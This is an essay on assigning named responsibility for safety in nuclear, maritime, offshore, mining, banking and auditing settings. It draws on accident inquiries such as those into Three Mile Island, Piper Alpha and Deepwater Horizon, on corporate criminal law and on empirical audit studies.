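Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted in 1994, each member country must ensure that prime responsibility for the safety of a nuclear installation rests with the holder of its licence. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety principles, the licence holder cannot delegate this responsibility, so it remains answerable for safety even when suppliers advise it or regulators inspect the installation. The principle resembles channelling, but it concerns preventing accidents rather than paying for them. It determines which company must act but doesn't identify a responsible person within that company.

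In the United States, only people personally licensed by the NRC, the nuclear regulator, and trainees under supervision may operate a reactor's controls. A senior reactor operator, who holds a higher licence, directs them. Candidates must pass a written examination and a practical test for their plant, and licensed operators are retested regularly. In an emergency, a senior operator may approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions to protect the public, much as a pilot may break a flight rule. The NRC can suspend or revoke an operator's licence.

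### Divided responsibility at Three Mile Island

The operators on duty at Three Mile Island in March 1979 held NRC licences. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed the system contained too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and the core then overheated.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which Jimmy Carter set up under the mathematician John Kemeny, traced part of this mistake to how several organisations had shared the training. It found that the utility, Metropolitan Edison, had the legal duty to train its operators but too little expertise to do it alone. The utility hired Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor system, to provide part of the programme. Babcock & Wilcox was responsible only for the part in its contract, and its instructors did not know the plant's exact operating procedures. Its simulator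 could not reproduce the conditions the operators later faced.

The NRC's examinations did not correct this. The utility tended to treat a pass as proof of good training. The NRC had few staff to supervise licensing, and many of them had never worked in a power plant. Because the NRC's reviews of new plants focused on single failures, the training did not prepare operators for two independent failures at once. The commission found the training met the NRC's standards but called those standards "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*.

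The utility therefore had the duty, the supplier had the knowledge, and the regulator set the test. In early 1978, after a similar valve stuck open at another plant, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that operators needed clearer instructions about when to reduce emergency cooling, but the company had not sent such instructions to its customers by the time of the accident.

Kemeny's commission agreed with the principle of prime responsibility, under which the utility must answer for safety, but doubted that every electric company had the skills to run a reactor. It recommended that companies meet higher management standards before receiving a licence. It also wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. The government kept the five but gave the chairman more authority, especially in emergencies.

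### Rickover's navy

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme until 1982, argued that only a person can be responsible, and that people who delegate a task remain just as responsible for it. He thought that if nobody could identify the responsible person after a failure, nobody had really been responsible.

Rickover interviewed officers himself before accepting them into the programme. Captains of nuclear ships wrote to him directly about problems, and his representatives in the shipyards reported to him rather than to local managers. He also held a post in the civilian atomic energy agency, which gave him authority over reactor design as well as naval operations. A 1982 presidential order preserved this combined post for his successors and set the term at eight years, long enough for most directors to face the results of their own decisions.

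The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. It combined personal responsibility with ample funding, standardised designs and control over officers' careers, so it is impossible to tell how much personal responsibility contributed to this impressive record. A commercial company would also struggle to copy an arrangement in which one official approves the design, selects the operators and hears their complaints.

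### The designated person ashore

Shipping companies have a more modest version of Rickover's direct line. The International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in 1993, after the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster. The code became compulsory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in 1998, and for most other large ships and mobile drilling rigs in 2002.

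Under the code, every company must designate a person ashore with direct access to the highest level of management. This person monitors the safety of each ship and makes sure it gets enough resources and support. In the Herald's fleet, a designated person could have taken the captains' request for bridge lights to the directors after managers refused it. The directors would then have had to make a decision, though they might also have refused.

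The master (captain), not the designated person, commands the ship and has overriding authority on safety, even when the company's managers disagree, according to MarineLink. *Arrogance, or Ignorance?* (2024), from CHIRP, a British charity that publishes confidential safety reports, shows the limits of the post. In one report, a master ignored contractual requirements, against the designated person's advice, during an incident with the system that holds a vessel in position. In another, a company's head of safety led potential buyers into an enclosed space, where the air may be deadly, without precautions. A safety title does not prove competence, and the international guidance on a designated person's qualifications is not binding.

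Before-and-after studies of the code are mildly encouraging. Tzannatos and Kokotos (2009) examined accidents on Greek-flagged ships between 1993 and 2006 and found that human error caused a smaller share of them after the code took effect. But that share can fall even if safety doesn't improve. If accidents from human error stay at 60 a year while other accidents rise from 40 to 60, the share drops from 60% to 50%. Governments also tightened crew training standards and port inspections in the same years. An expert group that assessed the code for the International Maritime Organization in 2005 reported benefits where companies had embraced it, but the group relied heavily on questionnaires, which careful companies are probably more willing to answer.

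As with safety management systems in aviation, none of this evidence isolates the effect of the named person. A better study would follow individual warnings and record how many reached the directors and how the directors responded.

### The installation manager on Piper Alpha

An offshore installation manager has a role on an oil platform similar to that of a ship's master. British law had required such a manager since the 1970s, so Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental, had one on 6 July 1988. That evening, workers restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and the accident killed 167 men, according to Hansard (1990), the record of Britain's Parliament.

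Piper Alpha's installation manager had the authority to order an evacuation but did not use it effectively. Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* quotes the risk researcher Elisabeth Paté-Cornell on his "state of panic" and inability to give orders. She thought he probably knew that the fire had blocked the routes to the lifeboats. Men gathered in the accommodation block to wait for instructions and for helicopters that could not land. At least 81 of them died there, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found no systematic attempt to lead them out, according to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990). Many of the 61 survivors had stopped waiting for orders and climbed or jumped into the sea.

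The managers of two neighbouring platforms also failed to act quickly. After the first explosion, both platforms kept pumping oil into the pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha, which helped to feed the fire. Their managers could see the flames and had the power to stop production, but they hesitated while they sought information and consulted others. Each platform had a named person, but the law had not ensured that this person could take an expensive decision alone and under stress.

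Government inspectors also missed the platform's problems. They had visited in June 1988, weeks before the disaster, and their findings contrasted strikingly with the evidence Cullen heard, according to the Oil & Gas Journal.

### What changed after Cullen

After Cullen's inquiry, British operators had to submit a safety case, a document that identifies an installation's main hazards and explains how the company controls them. In *Management Responsibility for Offshore Safety*, John King, an official at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, set out what the regulator wanted from managers. He called for a clear line of accountability from the board to the lowest supervisor, normally the same line that controls the business. He also wanted companies to state how they assess an installation manager's ability to command. Safety advisers would have a channel to the most senior managers but would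 not take over the line managers' responsibility.

Since 1995, British regulations have required a competent person to be in charge of an installation at all times. The company that operates or owns the installation appoints this person and commits an offence if it leaves an unsuitable person in charge. The post can pass to someone else as the work changes, provided everyone knows who holds it.

The company that needs an offshore installation manager also decides whether its candidate is competent. Jennings (2017), in *The Oil and Gas Industry, the Offshore Installation Manager (OIM)*, argued that this arrangement, together with the division of safety and environmental duties among government departments, weakened responsibility for the assessment. A reactor operator must instead pass a government examination, although the Three Mile Island accident showed that such an examination can also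 test the wrong things.

### Two people in charge of everything

Appointing a second responsible person can create new problems. CHIRP's *Who's In Charge?* contains an anonymous account of a diamond-mining vessel off Africa. The local country's law made the mine manager responsible for everything on board, while international law gave that responsibility to the ship's master. The master could apparently have gone to prison for a decision the mine manager had made without consulting him, and relations between the two became strained.

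The manager and the master could each give orders, but neither could control what the other did. If the manager wanted to keep mining as a storm approached and the master wanted to leave, the law supported both. The usual problem of diffusion did not arise, because nobody could assume that the danger was someone else's responsibility.

Under a compromise between the company and the government, the master had full charge while the ship was moving or anchoring. When the ship was in position, the mine manager ran the mining, but the master remained responsible for the safety of the ship and everyone aboard, which in effect gave him a veto. The two could still argue about whether a particular decision affected safety, but when one side has a veto, most such arguments end with the work stopping.

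Having one person in charge does not help if that person lacks the skills for half of the job. A similar case in British waters shows why crews worry about this. In a report to CHIRP, a seafarer objected to a proposal to put an offshore project manager in charge of a vessel while it worked on a well. The seafarer knew of an earlier incident in which a crew's leaders, who did not understand currents, had almost let a unit run aground.

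### Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon also had two leaders, both employed by its owner, Transocean. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain was in charge while it travelled between wells or in an emergency. On 20 April 2010, the rig was working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas rose to the surface and exploded, killing 11 people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) attributed the dual command to a "clerical error" by the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered. According to gCaptain, a maritime news site, separate captains and installation managers were not standard in the industry.

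The master of the mining vessel was always responsible for safety, whereas command of Deepwater Horizon was supposed to change hands at the start of an emergency, when people had the least time to discuss it. Nobody transferred command, and after the explosions the captain asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect the rig from the well because he did not know he had the authority to do it himself. *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports testimony that few of the crew knew who was in charge that night and that even a senior Transocean official was unaware of the chain of command.

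The confusion over disconnecting may have made little difference, because another crew member had already tried to disconnect before the captain received permission, and the signal had never left the control panel. The earlier failure to shut down the engines when gas alarms sounded on the bridge was probably more serious. The Coast Guard thought that shutting them down immediately might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. The bridge crew had no training or procedure for when to do this, and clearer command would not have given them that knowledge.

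Transocean was subject to the ISM Code and had a history of violating it. The captain recalled that his training on the company's safety management system was a slide presentation whose contents he could not remember. The Coast Guard's commandant later accepted most of the investigation but rejected its finding that the Marshall Islands had failed to ensure that the rig followed the rules, according to Winston & Strawn's *U.S. Coast Guard Issues its Final Action on the Deepwater Horizon* (2011).

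### Ultimate authority for one, stop-work authority for all

In 2013, the US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement issued a rule that addressed command of offshore facilities, and companies had until June 2014 to comply. The text on eCFR requires each offshore operator to identify the person with ultimate work authority on each facility. If several facilities work together, such as a drilling rig attached to a platform, one person must have this authority over the whole operation. Everyone must know who that person is, including when the job passes to someone else. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action they judge most effective.

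The same rule gives every worker the authority and the responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Others must obey immediately. Only the person with ultimate work authority can decide that the danger has passed and let work resume. This division is sensible because restarting too early can kill people, whereas an unnecessary stop usually just costs money.

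However, giving everyone the power to stop a job brings back the bystander problem. Suppose five workers notice a leak and each has a 20% chance of stopping the job. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 67%. If each worker's chance rises to 40%, the combined chance rises to 92%. But workers take cues from one another. *The Roles of Different Stakeholders* (National Academies, 2018) describes a workshop at which the drilling executive Michael Fry recalled an incident on his first day offshore. Everyone else was standing around, so he assumed that what he saw was normal and did nothing.

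Managers can also discourage people from using their authority to stop a job. David Walker of the oil services company Halliburton told the workshop that pressure from middle managers leads workers to keep quiet, and that managers should thank a person who stops a job even when the person is wrong. He knew of companies that celebrated stoppages costing millions of dollars. *Leadership, commitment, and responsibility* (2021), from Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, listed reluctance to stop the job among the problems the regulator had found. It suggested that such problems might start with how companies set targets for their executives.

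### How the court divided the blame

In September 2014, federal judge Carl Barbier assigned 67% of the fault for the Macondo blowout to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, which had cemented the well. He found BP grossly negligent and the other two negligent. Staff from both BP and Transocean had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. As with the Herald, responsibility existed but was divided.

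Transocean had less to lose from a spill than its share of the fault suggests, because BP had agreed in the drilling contract to cover Transocean's liability for pollution from the well. Barbier had ruled in 2012 that this promise applied to compensation even if Transocean had been grossly negligent, though not to punitive damages or civil penalties. Government penalties restored some of Transocean's incentive to prevent spills, since it agreed in 2013 to pay $1.4 billion.

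Prosecutors also charged the two BP supervisors on the rig with manslaughter, but dropped those charges in 2015. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour, and a jury acquitted the other of the same offence.

### The four tests compared

The evidence on named roles comes from accidents, so it is better for showing how a role can fail than for predicting how much safety a good one adds.

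| Role | One person per decision | Can stop work | Proven competence | Line to the top that bypasses production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed senior reactor operator | Yes, on each shift | Yes | Government examination for that plant | Not part of the licence |
| Captain of a nuclear ship under Rickover | Yes | Yes | Personal selection and examinations | Yes, to Rickover |
| Ship's master | Yes | Yes | Government certificate | Through the designated person |
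| Designated person ashore | No command role | No | Guidance only | Yes |
| British installation manager since 1995 | Yes, though the post can move | Yes | The company decides | Depends on the company |
| US holder of ultimate work authority | Yes, even across attached facilities | Yes, as can every worker | Mostly left to the company | Workers can report to the regulator |

It is hard for one commercial post to pass every test. The people who can stop work are in the chain of command and are usually responsible for production too. Someone outside that chain can take a warning past the production managers but cannot give orders on the rig or ship. A company therefore needs at least two posts with different powers. A ship's master and the designated person ashore have complementary powers, whereas the two leaders of Deepwater Horizon could both claim authority over the same decision.

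Competence is the easiest of the four to overlook, because an installation manager can run a platform smoothly for years without facing an emergency. Realistic drills would expose some weaknesses. Deepwater Horizon's crew held fire drills at the same time every week and excused the drilling staff from them. The crew had never practised for a blowout that would force them to abandon the rig.

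## Personal duties and sanctions for senior executives

After an accident, investigators can usually identify who was in charge of the ship, reactor or platform. But directors in a distant office make most of the decisions about money and staff, and in a large company they rarely know enough about any one hazard to be guilty of a crime. If courts can convict the company only when a director is guilty, the company escapes conviction too.

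### Why the case against the Herald's owner failed

A company has no mind of its own, so under the identification doctrine, English courts would convict one of manslaughter only if somebody senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was also guilty. At the Herald trial in 1990, Mr Justice Turner told the jury to acquit the ferry company and the five most senior of the seven individuals, according to *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), a report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. The case against the company failed because prosecutors did not have enough evidence against anyone who counted as its directing mind.

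Turner also refused to let the prosecutors add together several people's small faults to make one serious enough for criminal liability, an approach known as aggregation. He refused even though Sheen's inquiry had described the company as infected from top to bottom with "the disease of sloppiness".

This gave companies a reason to leave responsibility vague, because a company with a powerful safety director would have been easier to convict than one without. Nobody at the ferry company had been in charge of safety as a whole, so it was almost impossible to find a directing mind whose failure could count as the company's. The Law Commission reported critics' warning that unscrupulous managers could benefit from spreading safety work among semi-independent units.

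The prosecution might have failed even with aggregation. Under the test Turner applied, the risk of sailing with the doors open had to be obvious to a prudent person in the defendant's position. Captains from the company testified that the risk had never occurred to them, even though captains in the fleet had asked for warning lights. Witnesses from other shipping lines took different precautions but did not call the company's system obviously dangerous. A standard based on industry practice does little to check an industry in which carelessness is normal.

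### The Corporate Manslaughter Act

By 1996 English prosecutors had brought only four manslaughter cases against companies, and the only conviction was of a one-man business. Parliament passed the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior management's role must be a substantial element in the breach.

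Roper (2022) explains in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* that prosecutors can combine the conduct of several senior managers, none of whom has to be grossly negligent individually. She counted 29 convictions from 42 prosecutions (69%) by April 2021. Under the old law, prosecutors had secured convictions against eight of the 30 companies they charged.

Most of the convicted companies were small. About 86% had a turnover of £10 million or less, and only one had more than £50 million. The first company convicted, Cotswold Geotechnical, had eight employees and a single director. Senior management was clearly involved, since the director had been on site shortly before an unsupported pit collapsed and killed a geologist. The court fined the company £385,000, payable over ten years, and it went into liquidation.

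Large organisations have done better in court. They were the defendants in five of the 13 failed prosecutions. One, a hospital trust, spent nearly £500,000 on its successful defence. The definition of senior management also favours them, because it covers only people who play a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it. A parliamentary committee gave the example of a death caused by very senior managers at a factory. A small company with only that factory would be liable, but a company with ten factories might not be prosecuted at all.

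Roper thinks critics blame this definition too much for the small number of cases, which she attributes more to the complicated process of investigating and charging them. Her argument is plausible, since prosecutors have been willing to charge large organisations. But so many small companies pleaded guilty that courts have hardly had to interpret the definition, and its effect on a company with several layers of management is still mostly untested.

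Whether the number of cases is disappointing depends on which forecast it is compared with. Campaigners had expected about 45 a year, according to the workplace safety magazine Hazards. The government predicted 10 to 13 extra prosecutions a year, or 3% to 4% of work-related deaths. Because deaths at work later fell, Roper calculates that the same percentage would have meant 40 to 60 prosecutions in the decade after the first case. There were 42, near the bottom of that range. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* gives provisional figures of 40 prosecutions and 29 convictions between 2011 and 2023, with no prosecutions in 2018 or 2019. In Scotland, trade union researchers found no recorded prosecutions, according to the safety charity RoSPA.

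### When one manager's crime becomes the company's

Since 29 June 2026, there has been a second way to convict a company. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an organisation is guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Parliament had introduced a similar rule for economic crimes in December 2023, according to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. The definition of a senior manager resembles the one in the 2007 Act and covers many more people than the old "directing mind" test did.

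Under section 250, a company is vicariously liable for its senior managers' crimes. It cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the offence, as Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250*. The law firm Kingsley Napley notes in *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) that prosecutors could use the section to convict a company of gross negligence manslaughter where the 2007 corporate manslaughter offence would be hard to prove.

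| Basis for convicting the company | Whose conduct counts | Must one person be guilty of the crime? | Can prosecutors combine several people's faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification doctrine | The company's directing mind | Yes | No |
| 2007 Act | Senior management as a group | No | Yes |
| 2026 Act | Any senior manager | Yes | No |

Section 250 would probably not have changed the result of the Herald trial, because the prosecutors could not prove that any senior individual was guilty. The section is more useful where one manager below the board ignored a serious warning. The 2007 Act suits cases where several senior managers each failed to act.

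Both Acts punish the company, but prosecutors can charge its managers separately. After two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed, a court fined their employer, Greenfeeds, £2 million and sentenced a senior manager to 13 years in prison for manslaughter. British safety law also allows prosecutors to charge a director whose consent, connivance or neglect led to the company's offence.

These sanctions still depend on showing what an executive did or failed to do. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Inspecting Major Hazard Leadership and Investigating Leadership Failures in Major Accidents*, a guide for inspectors of chemical plants and similar sites, acknowledges that there is no specific legal duty of safety leadership. In most major accidents, somebody in the organisation had information suggesting that its safeguards were weak. Inspectors therefore question senior leaders directly, normally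 without the company's safety specialists present, to test whether the leaders understand the hazards themselves.

### American executives who did not know

If guilt requires knowledge, executives can protect themselves by not asking questions. American food and drug law removes much of this protection through the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Under this doctrine, an executive can be guilty of a misdemeanour because of the position they held, even if they did not know about the violation or take part in it.

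In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a company president whose firm had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. There was no evidence that he had handled the shipments personally, and the jury could not agree on a verdict against the company. The justices decided, five to four, that Congress could place the burden on the person in a position to prevent the danger rather than on customers who could do nothing about it.

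*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to a much larger business. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. An executive can avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but the law requires great foresight and vigilance.

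Park's fine was $250, but executives can also go to prison. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, two executives of an Iowa egg company, Austin and Peter DeCoster, pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. Each received a three-month prison sentence, which an appeals court upheld in 2016.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine solves the problem that defeated prosecutors in the Herald of Free Enterprise case, because authority is easier to prove than knowledge. It also gives executives a reason to look for bad news. Without it, learning of a problem is more likely to create a legal duty to act than to remove one. But the doctrine lets courts punish some people who did not know they were doing anything wrong, and the four dissenters in *Dotterweich* objected to this. Prosecutors use it sparingly, mostly for food, drugs and pollution, so the risk to any one executive is small. I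 know of no similar rule that makes a chief executive personally guilty of every fatal safety violation in a mine or factory.

### The mine chief and the production reports

Don Blankenship's case shows what prosecutors must do to prove an executive's state of mind. Blankenship ran Massey Energy, whose Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia exploded in April 2010, killing 29 miners. The evidence against him was unusually good because he managed the mine closely. He received production figures every half hour and daily reports of safety violations, and he secretly recorded many of his own telephone calls.

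Prosecutors argued that Don Blankenship, the chief executive of Massey Energy, had conspired to break mine safety rules, because he kept demanding more coal while refusing the staff and time the Upper Big Branch mine needed to comply. They did not charge him with causing the 2010 explosion there. A jury convicted him of the conspiracy in December 2015. He received the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

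The conspiracy charge was only a misdemeanour. The jury acquitted Blankenship of felony charges of misleading investors and regulators about safety, which carried much longer sentences. Under American law, he therefore faced more prison time for what he told shareholders about the mine than for how he ran it.

A more cautious chief executive who set the same production targets but left the details to others, read fewer reports and recorded no calls would have been much harder to convict.

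### Tepco's executives

The central issue in the Fukushima cases was how executives should have responded to a warning. In 2008 Tepco's engineers used a government body's assessment of earthquake risk to estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the plant. Executives asked outside experts to study the question further. The plant had no adequate protection against such a wave when the tsunami arrived in 2011.

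Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of three former executives for professional negligence causing death and injury. Many of the victims were hospital patients who had died after the evacuation. A Tokyo court acquitted all three in 2019, finding that they could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty to be required to shut the plant down. Japan's Supreme Court upheld two of the acquittals in March 2025, by which time the third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died.

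Shareholders had more success at first. In 2022 another Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay Tepco about 13.3 trillion yen. It concluded that the earthquake assessment was reliable enough to require action, such as making important buildings watertight. The Tokyo High Court reversed the award in June 2025, finding that the assessment had not given the executives enough reason to foresee the disaster.

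The executives could not have paid an award of that size, and any money they did pay would have gone to the company, not directly to evacuees. Years after the executives' decision, two courts disagreed on how strong a warning must be before an executive has to spend money on it. A rule requiring a named executive to accept or reject such a warning by a fixed date, with written reasons, would have made it harder to use further study to postpone the decision, though it would not have settled whether the forecast was right.

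### The Senior Managers Regime in British banks

British banking regulators have tried to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. After the financial crisis and a series of scandals, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that senior bankers had avoided accountability by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Regulators had struggled to connect a bank's failures to any individual senior executive.

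The Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, has four main parts:

- Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which describes the areas they answer for.
- The bank keeps a responsibilities map showing how these areas fit together, so that gaps and overlaps are easier to see.
- A regulator must approve the person before they take the post. The bank, unlike the employer of an offshore installation manager, cannot decide alone that its candidate is competent.
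- The manager must take reasonable steps to prevent the bank from breaking the rules in their area.

Suppose a bank breaks a rule while moving its customers to a new computer system. To penalise a senior manager under the last of these duties, the regulator must show that the bank broke the rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Many older cases stalled on the question of who was responsible, which the documents now settle in advance. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped this requirement before the regime began.

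In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had accepted a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them adequately. A manager who relies on a contractor therefore still has a duty to test what the contractor says. Nobody clearly performed that duty for the operators' training at Three Mile Island.

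Regulators have rarely penalised senior managers publicly. In the best-known early case, in 2018, they fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, which had little to do with neglecting an area of responsibility. Penalties may be rare because managers have become more careful, or because cases remain slow and hard to prove.

The regulators' own evaluations were favourable but relied on what firms told them. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, reported that banks were taking the regime seriously, although many could not explain what its conduct rules meant in their own business. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's evaluation the next year, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving behaviour, but banks have an incentive to tell their regulator this. The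 rules also applied to every bank at once, so the evaluations could not compare banks under the regime with similar British banks outside it.

In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed to lighten the regime by requiring advance approval for fewer posts and giving firms more time to arrange cover when a manager left unexpectedly. The proposals kept the statements of responsibilities and the duty to take reasonable steps. This approach is sensible if the benefit comes from clear responsibility rather than paperwork, but the evaluations did not measure their effects separately.

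### What happened when auditors were named

This section includes finance and auditing because they provide data that hazardous industries lack. Fatal airline accidents are too rare to show whether having a named accountable role reduces them. But thousands of companies publish audited accounts every year, and several countries began naming the responsible auditor on a known date, so researchers can compare audits from before and after the change.

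An audit partner leads the team that checks a company's accounts. For years, British and American partners signed only their firm's name. Britain then required partners to sign their own. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies in the years just before and after the change, and also compared them with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

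Carcello and Li found fewer abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that seem out of line with a company's business and may be used to manipulate profits. Companies were also less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which express reservations about the accounts, and audit fees rose. In *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, Liu (2017) found that British financial analysts also had better information after the change, partly because audits had improved.

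The American rule was weaker. In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, first considered making partners sign audit reports in their own names, but audit firms objected that this would expose partners to lawsuits. From 31 January 2017, the report still carried only the firm's name, but firms had to name the partner in a separate form on the regulator's website within 35 days after the report first appeared in an official filing.

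In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of this rule by comparing the same companies' audits in the last year before naming and the first year after it. Several measures of quality improved, and fees rose. They then checked whether the same changes had occurred at companies that had already identified their audit partner at shareholder meetings, and at companies whose auditors had reported just before the rule took effect.

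Most of the apparent improvement disappeared. Eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no significant difference between the companies newly subject to the rule and the comparison groups. On the ninth, the newly covered companies recognised bad news in their accounts sooner. Their fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other comparison group.

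| Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: partner signs | Before and after, and with matched foreign companies | Better on several measures; higher fees |
| Netherlands: partner signs | Before and after, and with Britain | No substantial change in quality |
| United States: partner named in a separate form | Before and after | Better quality, higher fees, faster audits |
| United States: same rule | Before and after, and with companies the rule did not newly affect | Little clear change |

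The third row is from Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*. Burke and colleagues studied the same rule in the same first year as Cunningham and colleagues, so their different comparison groups largely explain why their conclusions differ. Something other than the rule was probably improving American audits at the time.

The contrast between Britain and the United States has several possible explanations. Signing one's own name may make a person feel more responsible than appearing later in a database. American partners also already faced more lawsuits and closer inspection, so naming them may have had less effect. The British change came during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious, although the foreign comparison should remove some of that effect. The Dutch result in *Audit quality effects of an individual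 audit engagement partner* counts against the first explanation, since Dutch partners signed their names and quality did not measurably change.

These studies carry over to hazardous industries only in part. Every audit already had a partner in charge who answered to the firm and to regulators, as opponents of the American rule argued, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024). The rules only made this role more public, whereas naming a person to check the Herald's doors would have put someone in charge of a danger that everyone had been leaving to others. The results are therefore a reason to doubt the value of publicity alone, but they are weak evidence against making someone responsible where nobody was before.

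### Chief executives who certify the accounts

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies to personally certify their companies' accounts. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can be imprisoned for up to ten years, or up to 20 if the false certification is wilful, which is a far heavier penalty than any an audit partner risked by being named on a form.

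Shortly before the Act, the securities regulator ordered executives at 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts, with a first deadline of 14 August 2002. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that certification had no detectable effect on these companies' market value. Hirtle (2006) looked only at bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose when executives certified. Banks' finances are hard for outsiders to judge, so investors may have learned more from a personal guarantee.

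Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined how companies managed their reported profits before and after the Act. After the Act, companies relied less on accounting adjustments and more on real business decisions to reach their targets, such as offering discounts to bring sales forward or cutting research. The Act also strengthened audits and internal controls, so the shift cannot be attributed to certification alone. Safety rules could have a similar effect, because an executive who has to certify a particular measure may improve it at the expense of something nobody has to certify.

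Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified that he had known about the fraud. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge. His signature proved he had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to convince the jury that he knew they were false.

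## When naming a person makes safety worse

Naming a responsible person can backfire in several ways. An executive who must certify one thing may neglect another. People who expect blame may hide their mistakes. The named person may have no power over the danger, and colleagues may stop watching for it because it is somebody else's job. Someone who must answer for a decision may choose the option that is easiest to defend, even if it isn't the safest.

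### People who fear blame stop reporting

Most near misses leave no trace. If an air traffic controller lets two aircraft pass too close together, perhaps only a few people know. If the controller could lose their licence for admitting it, the regulator may not learn of the hazard until it causes an accident.

In 1997, freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of the safety reports it had received. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007). Parliament changed the law in 2001, making it an offence for pilots, controllers and mechanics not to report safety problems. In return, the authority could not disclose their reports or use them to prosecute the people who filed them. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), this protection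 applied only to reports filed within 72 hours, and did not cover anyone involved in an accident, sabotage or negligence due to drugs or alcohol.

In the first year under the new law, reports from Danish air traffic control rose from 15 to 980. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the original 15 all seem to have been losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Controllers reported 40 to 50 such losses under the new law, about three times as many as before. Reports of problems in flight rose by over 75%, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to a conference.

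Protection was not the only possible cause, since reporting had also become compulsory and the air traffic service had set up a department of six investigators, who told each reporter what they had found. The earlier fall is in some ways better evidence that confidentiality matters, because it followed a loss of confidentiality alone. But part of that fall may have occurred because Denmark's accident investigators had stopped passing extra information to the authority.

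More reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. The Danish reports showed that private pilots were straying onto runways, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout, and the authority ran a campaign about it. Christensen reports 52 such incidents in 2003 and nine in 2006. The authority still received an average of about 3,700 reports a year, so a general drop in reporting probably does not explain the decline.

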